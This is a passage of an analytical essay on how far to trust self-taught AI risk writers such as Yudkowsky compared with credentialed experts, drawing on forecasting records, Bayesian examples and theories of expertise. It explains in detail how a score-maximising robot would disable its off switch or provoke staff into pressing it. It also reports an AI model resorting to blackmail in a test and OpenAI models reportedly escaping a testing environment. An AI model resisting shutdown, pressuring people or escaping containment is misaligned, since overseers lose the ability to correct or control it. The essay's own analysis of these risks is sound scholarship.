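Events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in 12, so a single surprise does not prove bad judgement. But the institute found the same pattern on three standard tests of AI systems, which covered competition mathematics, academic knowledge and comprehension of long texts. Across these and the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped, but all four results depended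 on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

The institute also found that participants who forecast the near future accurately were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than those who forecast it poorly. The AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and less wrong about AI progress, but a difference between two groups on a few related questions does not show that worried individuals were better forecasters. A person can also foresee rapid AI progress in mathematics and be quite wrong about whether a superintelligent system would kill anyone.

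Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had publicly disagreed about the same Olympiad medal, but this comparison did not score either of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters for predictions about AI. In the first results, from November 2025, the two groups gave similar answers to most questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress, as they had in 2022. The institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists.

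That last result is some evidence against the view that only computer scientists can say anything sensible about where AI is going. But these groups could agree and still all be wrong in the same direction, as both groups were about the Olympiad. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so it will take years to find out which forecasters deserve the most trust.

### Where the studies agree and clash

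The hiring studies and the contests both support judging people on the task itself. An employer learns more from a work sample than from years of schooling, and InnoCentive's sponsors found good solutions by testing entries without looking at names. But the two peer review experiments show that specialists who examine a piece of work closely can still disagree about it or be swayed by its author's reputation.

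In the InnoCentive contests, people further from the field were more likely to succeed, but people inside the field did better on the tournament's AI questions. Much of this difference is probably due to scoring, since failed entries don't matter in a contest that needs only one good answer, while every participant's errors count in a tournament. Deciding whether to believe a particular writer about extinction is more like the tournament, because no test would remove the wrong answers first.

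In the hiring studies, years of education predicted job performance poorly, but job knowledge tests predicted it well. The AI experts' advantage in the tournament may also have come from their knowledge of the subject, which would make the two findings consistent. People can acquire such knowledge with or without a degree.

None of these researchers tested self-taught AI risk writers, and it is not obvious which of the groups they studied these writers most resemble. Yudkowsky has a domain expert's long experience of the subject, but he lacks the scientific training that most of InnoCentive's successful outsiders had, and he did not become known through scored forecasts, as superforecasters do. How reliable he appears would therefore depend largely on which group he is compared with.

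## The published record of self-taught AI risk writers

Yudkowsky has published technical papers, many essays and a smaller number of forecasts with specific dates. Specialists can check the reasoning in the papers, and some of the forecasts have already proved right or wrong. The essays are harder to judge, and they contain most of his case that AI will kill everyone.

### A robot with an off switch

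Other researchers have probably used *Corrigibility* more than any of Yudkowsky's other technical papers. He wrote it with Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, and they presented it in January 2015 at an AI and ethics workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Soares was the first author, and Armstrong has a doctorate in mathematics, so the paper is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky could do alone.

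A corrigible system lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Soares and his co-authors asked what goal would give a machine no reason to interfere with its own off switch. Suppose a warehouse robot always picks the plan with the highest expected score. It gets 100 points for a full day's work and nothing if someone presses its off button, which happens one day in ten. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it gives up one point to disable the button. It therefore disables the button, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

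Rewarding the robot for shutting down can backfire. If it gets 150 points whenever someone presses the shutdown button, its best plan is to alarm the staff until someone presses it.

Armstrong had earlier suggested paying the robot exactly what it loses by stopping. Let *N* be its score from ordinary work, *S* its score for shutting down, and *E* an expected value. When someone presses the button, the robot receives *S* plus a payment of *E*(*N* | no press) − *E*(*S* | press). If the chance of a press is *p*, its expected total is

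(1 − *p*) *E*(*N* | no press) + *p* [*E*(*S* | press) + *E*(*N* | no press) − *E*(*S* | press)] = *E*(*N* | no press).

The chance *p* has cancelled out, so the robot gains nothing by simply making a press more or less likely.

But the robot now judges every plan by the days on which nobody presses the button. Suppose half of all days are busy and score 100, and the other half are slow and score 20. A robot that leaves its button alone expects 60. If it can get someone to press the button every slow morning, only the busy days count, and it expects 100. Calculating the payment more carefully removes this incentive, but the robot then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to put one on any machine it builds. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

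Researchers with conventional careers took up the shutdown problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind showed that some standard learning methods do not learn to avoid interruption and that others can be modified not to. The same year, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that the problem arises for a wide range of agents.

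*Corrigibility* is research in the ordinary sense, since readers can follow its algebra and others have built on it. Its relevance to current AI is less certain, because the robot it describes has an explicit score that engineers can rewrite, whereas a chatbot's goals, if it has any, are hard to locate among billions of weights.

### Decision theory and the essays

Specialists received *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, less favourably. It concerns choices that someone else has predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person should choose as if their choice determines what their way of reasoning produces everywhere it operates, including inside the predictor's model of them.

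Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he wrote that the paper made a significant point but fell short in clarity, use of existing literature and argument. This gives some support to Karpf's complaint about weak foundations. Soares later wrote a related paper with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and the Journal of Philosophy published it in 2020. The idea was evidently good enough for a leading journal once someone with the usual training helped present it.

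Yudkowsky has never submitted most of his writing to a journal. In June 2022 he set out his reasons for despair in a long online essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in computer science and helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity, but he thought Yudkowsky was much more confident than his arguments justified. He also objected that even if people must get the first dangerous system right, they can still learn from experiments on earlier systems. His reply was a kind of public expert review, but Yudkowsky was not required to revise his essay in response.

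### Forecasts with dates

| Made in | Yudkowsky's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology, "no later than 2010" | Wrong |
| 2001 | His team's AI would "reach transhumanity", "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team builds a world-changing AI, "a brain in a box in a basement" | Unsettled, but looks unlikely |
| 2021 | "At least 16%" for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened |

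Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected the first three in his June 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

The nanotechnology forecast resembles Yudkowsky's current view of AI. He expected the sudden arrival of machines that could build things atom by atom, and thought someone would almost certainly misuse them to destroy the world. He hoped a superintelligence would come first. He was about 20 then and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003, so it would be harsh to give the forecast much weight by itself.

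In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that his team would build its AI between 2005 and 2020, and even the latest date has passed. The Singularity Institute was also designing a programming language, Flare, that was supposed to solve problems no other language realistically could, but the project failed.

The 2008 forecast comes from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined programmers with a few deep insights and little computing power writing an AI that could improve its own code. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what is now called data. Developers have since spent enormous sums on both, which favours Hanson. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.

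Garfinkel makes this forecast sound a little more extreme than it was. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1 followed by 20 zeros) in not much more than a week. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky actually answered that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and output to grow by two to six orders of magnitude between then and the arrival of nanotechnology. That forecast is still astonishing, but it has not strictly failed, because nobody has yet built an AI that improves itself without human help.

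### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events could settle before it was too late to matter, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano recorded the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had said "My probability is at least 16%" and that he would have to think more before saying how much higher. He later stood by more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%" for a gold medal, and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

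Before the 2025 contest, Christiano confirmed on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would now judge the bet on that contest alone. He had always required that the system be built before the contest, which stops a later system from winning with answers it has already seen. Two companies' systems reached the gold standard that July. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the market then settled as a yes, with his confirmation.

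Under the persuasion tournament's scoring rule, where lower is better, Yudkowsky scores (1 − 0.16)², or about 0.71, and Christiano scores about 0.85. Yudkowsky also beat the typical forecasts of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, but he too thought a gold medal unlikely, and a guess of 50% would have scored better.

Christiano had agreed to give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win. Yudkowsky had put the probability of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%, and log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1. A reader who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that result. Christiano later said that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

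Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. Problem 6 is usually the hardest, but his rule substituted problem 3 if problem 3 was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. That applied in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 but no AI solved problem 3. In 2025 neither company's AI solved problem 6. Yudkowsky had given no figure for the hardest problem, so their forecasts for it cannot be compared.

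The gold medal was also a poor test of how fast AI was improving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than any it had managed. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for events that only Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Their long argument about the future of the world therefore produced little that could be checked beyond one Olympiad result.

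### Garfinkel's case and the replies

Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Deferring here means adopting a person's probability because that person holds it. Garfinkel did not base his argument on schooling, and he wrote in a footnote that some people are probably too dismissive of Yudkowsky because they attach too much importance to his "lack of traditional credentials". He also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it, which is hard to reconcile with the Techdirt reader's charge that Yudkowsky argues from authority.

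Garfinkel objected to the failed forecasts and also to arguments that he thought Yudkowsky had oversold. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, but the published case depended heavily on AI improving very suddenly, which many researchers have since come to doubt. Later, Yudkowsky relied on coherence arguments, which start from the fact that someone with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that each look good but together leave them poorer. According to these arguments, a highly capable AI would avoid this, and so would act as though it were pursuing one consistent goal. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had pointed out that the mathematics alone implies very little, because any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal.

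Garfinkel's final complaint was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these misses into account and still wrote as though his forecasting record were excellent.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest reply. He argued that people who break new ground will have mixed track records, and that cautious people look reliable partly because they never make large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and keep listening. In his example, Yudkowsky thinks the claims behind his plans are 90% likely to be right, and everyone else thinks 10%. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That is double the others' figure, which Ngo thought a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in funding research.

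Shah answered that exact probabilities can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then work to stop a pandemic that would kill everyone matters in only one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it matters in half of them. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand. His point is decisive for a charity dividing its money between AI and disease, but Ngo's is more useful to someone deciding whether to read Yudkowsky at all.

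Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start and guessed there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he admitted that he had not explained how he chose them, and called this "a significant oversight". He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised he couldn't defend that claim. He also said he might drop the example about coherence arguments, and that he had not properly supported his main conclusion about deference.

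Garfinkel's examples are a list of failures, which is a serious weakness because they cannot show how often Yudkowsky is right. But the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts would be wrong however Garfinkel had found them, and Yudkowsky spent years acting on them. Garfinkel rejected the suggestion that they were like a foolish school essay, since few people that age start an organisation to deal with the end of the world. The examples are good evidence that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident more than once.

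### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has given critics far more dates to check. According to his LessWrong biography, he left a doctoral program in philosophy to work for AI Impacts, a small research group. He therefore has no doctorate, though he almost certainly has a bachelor's degree. He later joined OpenAI and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

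In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story of the next five years. For 2022, he described large models trained on both images and text, and chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic. That was a good description of ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He expected AI to match expert players in 2025, but a system from Meta already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories, which has happened much less clearly than he predicted, if at all.

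The 2021 story is impressive because its predictions were specific enough that they could have proved wrong in either direction. But it is one person's best-known forecast, and people remember it partly because so much of it came true, while other amateurs' predictions from that year are largely forgotten.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027, and in one of its two endings they kill everyone. Early in 2026 his team graded the predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable ones were coming true at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace, while most of the others were on schedule. One measurable prediction was that a leading system would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the middle of 2025. The best score that summer was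 about 75%.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and they had a reputation to protect. Outsiders can look up a test score, but deciding whether a looser prediction about how people would use AI had come true took judgment. The grading is more believable because the forecasters admitted that progress was slower than they had predicted. At two-thirds of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in the 32 months after publication would take 48 months, until the spring of 2029. The grading does not test the later part of the scenario, in which the AI turns on people.

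### Yudkowsky's standing among researchers

Established researchers have long taken some of Yudkowsky's work seriously. The third edition of the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, published in 2010, discusses a chapter he wrote on designing AI that would not harm people. Max Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "the most important book of the decade". Publishers ask for such praise to sell books, so the textbook's discussion is stronger evidence.

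Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has disagreed with Yudkowsky about the probability of AI doom. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he called both LeCun's dismissal of the risk and Yudkowsky's certainty of doom extreme. His own figure is usually 10% to 20%, which he describes as a gut feeling. He treated Yudkowsky's view as one end of a real debate and did not comment on whether Yudkowsky understands neural networks.

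That omission became the main point of an online argument about MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. One critic objected that Yudkowsky has no education or research experience in deep learning, the method behind current AI, and that some specialists think he misunderstands its basics. A MIRI employee replied that a donor can find an expert to dismiss almost anyone. He thought donors should look at the whole range of expert opinion, which is divided, and mentioned Hinton as someone he trusted. The critic answered that Hinton had only discussed the danger in general. When the critic asked for a leading deep learning researcher who had vouched for Yudkowsky's technical competence, nobody in the exchange named one.

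The critic was right to separate these two matters, since a researcher can share Yudkowsky's fear without thinking he understands how engineers train a model. Yudkowsky's technical knowledge is relevant because much of his case depends on what that training does to a system's motives. But the critic would do better to find a technical mistake and explain it than to cite a lack of endorsements. That lack is weak evidence, since few researchers have any reason to publish an opinion on someone else's competence.

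Another participant pointed out that most machine learning experts dismissed the risk of extinction between 2005 and 2015, when some students were already worried. Yudkowsky was early to an idea that many experts now hold. Garfinkel accepts this but doubts that being early makes Yudkowsky a better judge of the probability. The first person to take a theory seriously may have been bolder than the evidence justified, and may since have become attached to the theory.

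### The attack on the book's evidence

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues, writing for Mechanize, attacked the evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without mentioning its authors' education. They say the chapter on why AI will have alien motives contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and "effectively zero empirical research". They found six real examples in the book's online appendix, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They argue that these examples support the opposite conclusion, because blackmail and antisemitism are human failings.

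They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more children, yet it produced people who love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce motives that are just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only alter genes, which shape a brain indirectly, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, because children raised where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral reliably grow up to agree.

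Their other main objection is to the claim that engineers will have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. They expect a long period in which AI systems are hard to control but too weak to take over, much as Microsoft is today, and think engineers could correct mistakes during that time. Christiano had made a related objection in 2022.

When the essay was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that the case for AI risk has to rest largely on logic, because the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. When researchers produce an early version of it in a test, critics call the test artificial. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would also be dangerous, so its motives need not be alien.

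The second reply is better because it means much of the danger remains even if Barnett and colleagues are right about blackmail and antisemitism. The first defends Yudkowsky and Soares against a demand for an actual hostile superintelligence, which Barnett and colleagues themselves say would be unreasonable. They ask instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and a theory of how training shapes motives ought to make some.

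The evidence has also changed since they wrote. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) mentions that two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment before July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development. An escape is a more serious failure than rudeness or flattery, and harder to dismiss as a patchable fault. But it does not show that the models had alien motives or would have harmed anyone to pursue them.

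Barnett and colleagues run a company that wants AI to advance, so they have a financial reason to reject the book. A reader can allow for that and still check whether the chapter contains any experiments.

### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon's warning reached far more people than most of Yudkowsky's writing. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) introduced him as "Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon". TIME named both his employers in its headline, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

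Coxon, 27, has a mathematics degree from Cambridge. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he won silver and bronze medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, graduated in 2020 and tried commodity trading. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI. He mostly worked on pre-training, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". Exame's *Ele trabalhou no Claude e no ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he co-authored a paper on making a model's internal workings easier to trace. None of these profiles mentions a doctorate.

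Coxon's jobs are a good reason to believe his claim that senior people in the companies express fears in private that they play down in public, since someone has to work there to hear them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon also told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his shares in the company vested. The first would have vested two months later, so it is hard to argue that he was trying to raise their value.

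The same jobs are much weaker evidence that the fears are correct. Three years of pre-training research teach a person how models learn to predict text, and may help them guess how quickly models will improve. But they give no experience of a superintelligence, which neither Coxon nor Yudkowsky has seen.

The size of Coxon's audience does not strengthen the case either, since, as Lichtenberg notes, a false warning can spread in the same way as a true one. Lichtenberg also points out that "more senior and more credentialed people" had given much the same warning before Coxon. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a similar 2024 post by Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted.

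Coxon has made at least one forecast with a date. According to Exame, he told the Wall Street Journal that the world was on course for many of the more aggressive scenarios, in which things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. Because he said "could", an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong.

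## Whether the researchers' example carries over to the risk writers

Yudkowsky's defenders cite Olah and Radford against anyone who mentions his schooling. But a critic may mean that nobody can be competent without a degree, that people without one are right less often, or that a writer on technical subjects should have research output that specialists have checked. Olah and Radford disprove the first claim, but two examples are little evidence against the second. If anything, they support the third, because specialists respect them for their output.

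### One exception

Olah has done first-rate machine learning research without a degree, and one such case is enough to refute the view that this research requires one. A critic might answer that Olah was trained by Michael Nielsen and at Google Brain. That is true, but a critic who says so has given up credentialism, because they now require training, wherever a person gets it, rather than a degree.

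The critic could also say that the rule was always about judging the danger of AI, and that tracing circuits does not show Olah can do that. This answers the counterexample, but the critic would still have trouble naming a degree that qualifies anyone to judge that danger.

### Two hundred exceptions

No number of exceptions refutes the statistical version of the dismissal, as some invented figures show. Suppose 11,000 people make technical claims about AI, and a person counts as reliable if most of their claims turn out to be correct. The last column gives each group's base rate, which is the share of its members who are reliable, and so the chance that a member is reliable when we know nothing else about them.

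| | People | Reliable | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a doctorate | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Without a doctorate | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Someone who trusted a random person without a doctorate would be wrong 98 times in 100, even though the 200 reliable people without one make up 40% of all the reliable people. A defender of self-taught writers could accurately list all 200 and cite the 40%, and still give the misleading impression that the degree hardly matters.

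The book mistakenly counts only successes, leaving out the 9,800 people who also had no doctorate but were unreliable. Anthropic's statement that about half its technical staff have doctorates has the same limitation, because it describes people who succeeded. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting only failures, as Garfinkel did when he listed Yudkowsky's worst forecasts.

Nobody knows the real figures. If only 400 people without doctorates had made technical claims and 200 of them were reliable, their base rate would be 50%, higher than the doctorate holders'. The example therefore shows only that a group can have a long list of exceptions and still have a very low base rate.

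Exceptions do show that the base rate is above zero. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, so enough evidence can convince someone who starts at 2% but not someone who starts at zero.

### Adding the work itself

Now suppose that 80% of the reliable people in each group have research output that specialists have checked, as do 5% of the unreliable people, through luck or careless reviewing. Among people with doctorates, 240 reliable people and 35 unreliable ones then have checked output, so someone with checked output has about an 87% chance of being reliable. Among people without doctorates, 160 reliable people and 490 unreliable ones have it, so the chance is only about 25%.

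The result changes if the output is much harder to fake.

| | Knowing nothing else | With output that 5% of unreliable people have | With output that 0.1% of unreliable people have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 30% | 87% | 99.7% |
| No doctorate | 2% | 25% | 94% |

In the middle column, a reader should still care a good deal about the doctorate, because there are so many unreliable people without one that even 5% of them outnumber the reliable people. In the last column, only about ten unreliable people without doctorates have the output, compared with 160 reliable ones, so it is hardly worth asking about the degree.

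At this point the output almost screens off the doctorate. The doctorate still multiplies the odds of reliability by 21 in every column, but a probability that is already 94% can't rise much further. The doctorate would add no information at all if no unreliable person could produce the output. It can also add nothing on a single claim. For example, anyone who has rerun and timed one of Keller Jordan's speed records learns nothing more about that time from his education.

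AI systems that write passable papers move a field from the last column back towards the middle one, so degrees may become more informative about newcomers than they were when Olah and Radford started.

A lack of checked output is also evidence. In the middle column's version of the example, a person with neither a doctorate nor checked output has about a 0.4% chance of being reliable. But the chance is that low only because most reliable people have checked output. In a subject where nobody can produce it, its absence is not evidence of whether a person is reliable.

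### A model, a circuit and a forecast

Yudkowsky's defenders cite Olah and Radford's lack of a degree but leave out the work that made a degree unimportant for them. Yudkowsky's case that AI will kill everyone differs from that work in four ways.

| | Trained model | Traced circuit | Forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon can anyone test it? | Days to months | Hours, if the weights are public | Perhaps not for decades |
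| Can others rerun it? | Yes, with the code, data and chips | Yes, on the same network | No, but they can check the reasoning |
| Is the tested claim the disputed one? | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Who selected the person? | Contests, then employers | A fellowship, a mentor and employers | Mostly donors and readers |

Other researchers could test Radford's first GPT model against their own, and a team at Google beat it within four months. Yudkowsky's forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone may stay unsettled for as long as nobody builds one. If he is right, nobody will be alive to credit him, and twenty years without a catastrophe would not refute him, because he could say that the dangerous machine had not been built yet.

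Two careful readers of Yudkowsky's argument may disagree about whether a gap in it is serious. Disagreements about the exam scores Radford reported are easier to settle because both sides can rerun the test. Among Yudkowsky's works, the algebra in *Corrigibility* is an exception because readers can check it.

When events do test one of Yudkowsky's claims, it is usually not one his critics focus on. The Olympiad gold medal gave some evidence about how fast AI was improving, but his critics mostly dispute his claims about what a superintelligence would want and whether engineers could correct it. Similarly, Olah's car circuit supports his account of one image network but adds almost no support for his opinions on how dangerous AI is.

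Google and OpenAI stood to lose by hiring a bad researcher, and they could examine Olah and Radford closely. Yudkowsky founded his own institute, so no employer or admissions committee chose him. Peter Thiel, whose fellowship supported Olah, was also a major early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. But Olah then had to satisfy the researchers at Google Brain, while Yudkowsky mainly had to keep the support of donors and readers. Many of them support him because he has convinced them, so their number is better evidence that he is persuasive than that he is right.

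A critic who cares about output can therefore admire Olah and doubt Yudkowsky without contradiction.

### Three prizewinners who disagree

Yudkowsky's defenders have a strong reply. All four points count against professors too. Examiners do not ask doctoral candidates to forecast human extinction, and they would have no way to mark the answer. A professor who says AI is safe is also making a forecast that nobody can check by rerunning an experiment. If untested forecasts deserve no attention, neither do the reassuring ones, including the one a government relies on when it carries on as usual.

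Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have similar qualifications but disagree about the danger of AI, so a reader could not infer their views from their qualifications alone. All three have doctorates, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. LeCun also worked under Hinton in Toronto after finishing his doctorate. In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but LeCun thinks the fear is absurd.

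They have also made bad forecasts despite their training. Hinton overestimated AI in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. LeCun underestimated AI in January 2022, when he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3, trained only on text, would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly, though LeCun can still argue that they do not understand the answer.

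The reply defeats any critic who rejects Yudkowsky's forecast because he has no doctorate and then accepts LeCun's because LeCun has one. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's forecast, because showing that professors lack a tested method for forecasting extinction does not show that he has one.

### Goldman on choosing between experts

A reader faced with this disagreement can try to judge the issue or try to judge the people, a choice that *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* sets out. Judging the issue is hard for someone who knows much less than either side. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, therefore looked for ways to judge the people, and listed five kinds of evidence:

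- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other's
- how many other experts agree with them
- what other experts think of their competence, including any credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track record.

Goldman thought the track record might be the best of these. A layperson usually cannot check an expert's claim when the expert makes it, but can sometimes check it later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell when it is working again.

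Radford does well by this standard, because anybody can use a chatbot descended from GPT and see that it works. Laypeople find Olah harder to assess because few of them can read a grid of weights, so they depend on specialists who can. LeCun has an excellent record of building neural networks, including some that banks used to read cheques in the 1990s. Yudkowsky has made a few forecasts with dates attached, and the results are mixed. A reader following Goldman should trust LeCun far more than Yudkowsky on how to build AI, but neither has a record that would justify much trust on extinction.

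Goldman also explains why a credential can be evidence of ability. Students trained by people with a proven record have probably acquired some of the same ability. Machine learning professors can point to working systems, so their signature on a thesis is good evidence that the student can do research on such systems. No group has a comparable record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so nobody can certify anyone else's ability to do it. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's criticism that mental health professionals took credentials very seriously although the evidence for their expertise was doubtful.

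He is wary of counting how many experts are on each side. Suppose, with invented figures, that a writer would predict catastrophe with probability 0.6 if one were coming and 0.3 if not. The writer's prediction doubles the odds of catastrophe, because 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. If a follower repeats 80% of what the writer says, whether or not it is true, the two opinions together still only double the odds, because (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8) = 2. But if a critical colleague would agree 80% of the time when the writer is right and 40% when the writer is wrong, the colleague's agreement raises the multiplier to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4) = 4.

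A thousand LessWrong readers who took their estimates from Yudkowsky would add almost no evidence beyond his own opinion, and the same goes for students who simply copied LeCun. Hinton's worry counts for more, because he came to it largely by comparing how digital systems and brains learn. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle that followers' opinions add no evidence to their leader's is not true in general. It could fail if followers were good at choosing whom to follow, since their choice would then be evidence about the leader. But for that to apply here, we would need some sign that Yudkowsky's readers, or LeCun's students, had chosen well.

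Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. LeCun spent years working for Meta, Olah's fortune depends on Anthropic, and Yudkowsky's reputation depends on the danger being real. A reader can give slightly less weight to what all three say, but this does not favour either side very clearly.

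### Collins and Evans on kinds of expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish two kinds of expertise that a doctorate usually combines, and they define neither in terms of a degree. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself.

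Harry Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same written questions about the subject. None of the nine specialists who compared their answers identified Collins as the outsider. Deep learning researchers could give Yudkowsky the same kind of test with his name hidden, though nobody seems to have tried this. A reader would learn more from the result than from his school record.

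How people word a question can determine whose expertise counts. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, government scientists treated the problem as one about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation, and paid little attention to the farmers. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue in *Expertise revisited II* that the problem was about sheep farming on radioactive pasture. The farmers were experts on that question, although they had no scientific qualifications.

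"Will AI kill everyone?" combines several questions that require different expertise. LeCun and Olah have contributory expertise in how neural networks learn, while Yudkowsky has interactional expertise at best. Yudkowsky has modest contributory expertise on whether a machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off, because other researchers have used his published work on that question. None of the three is an expert on whether governments could enforce a worldwide halt.

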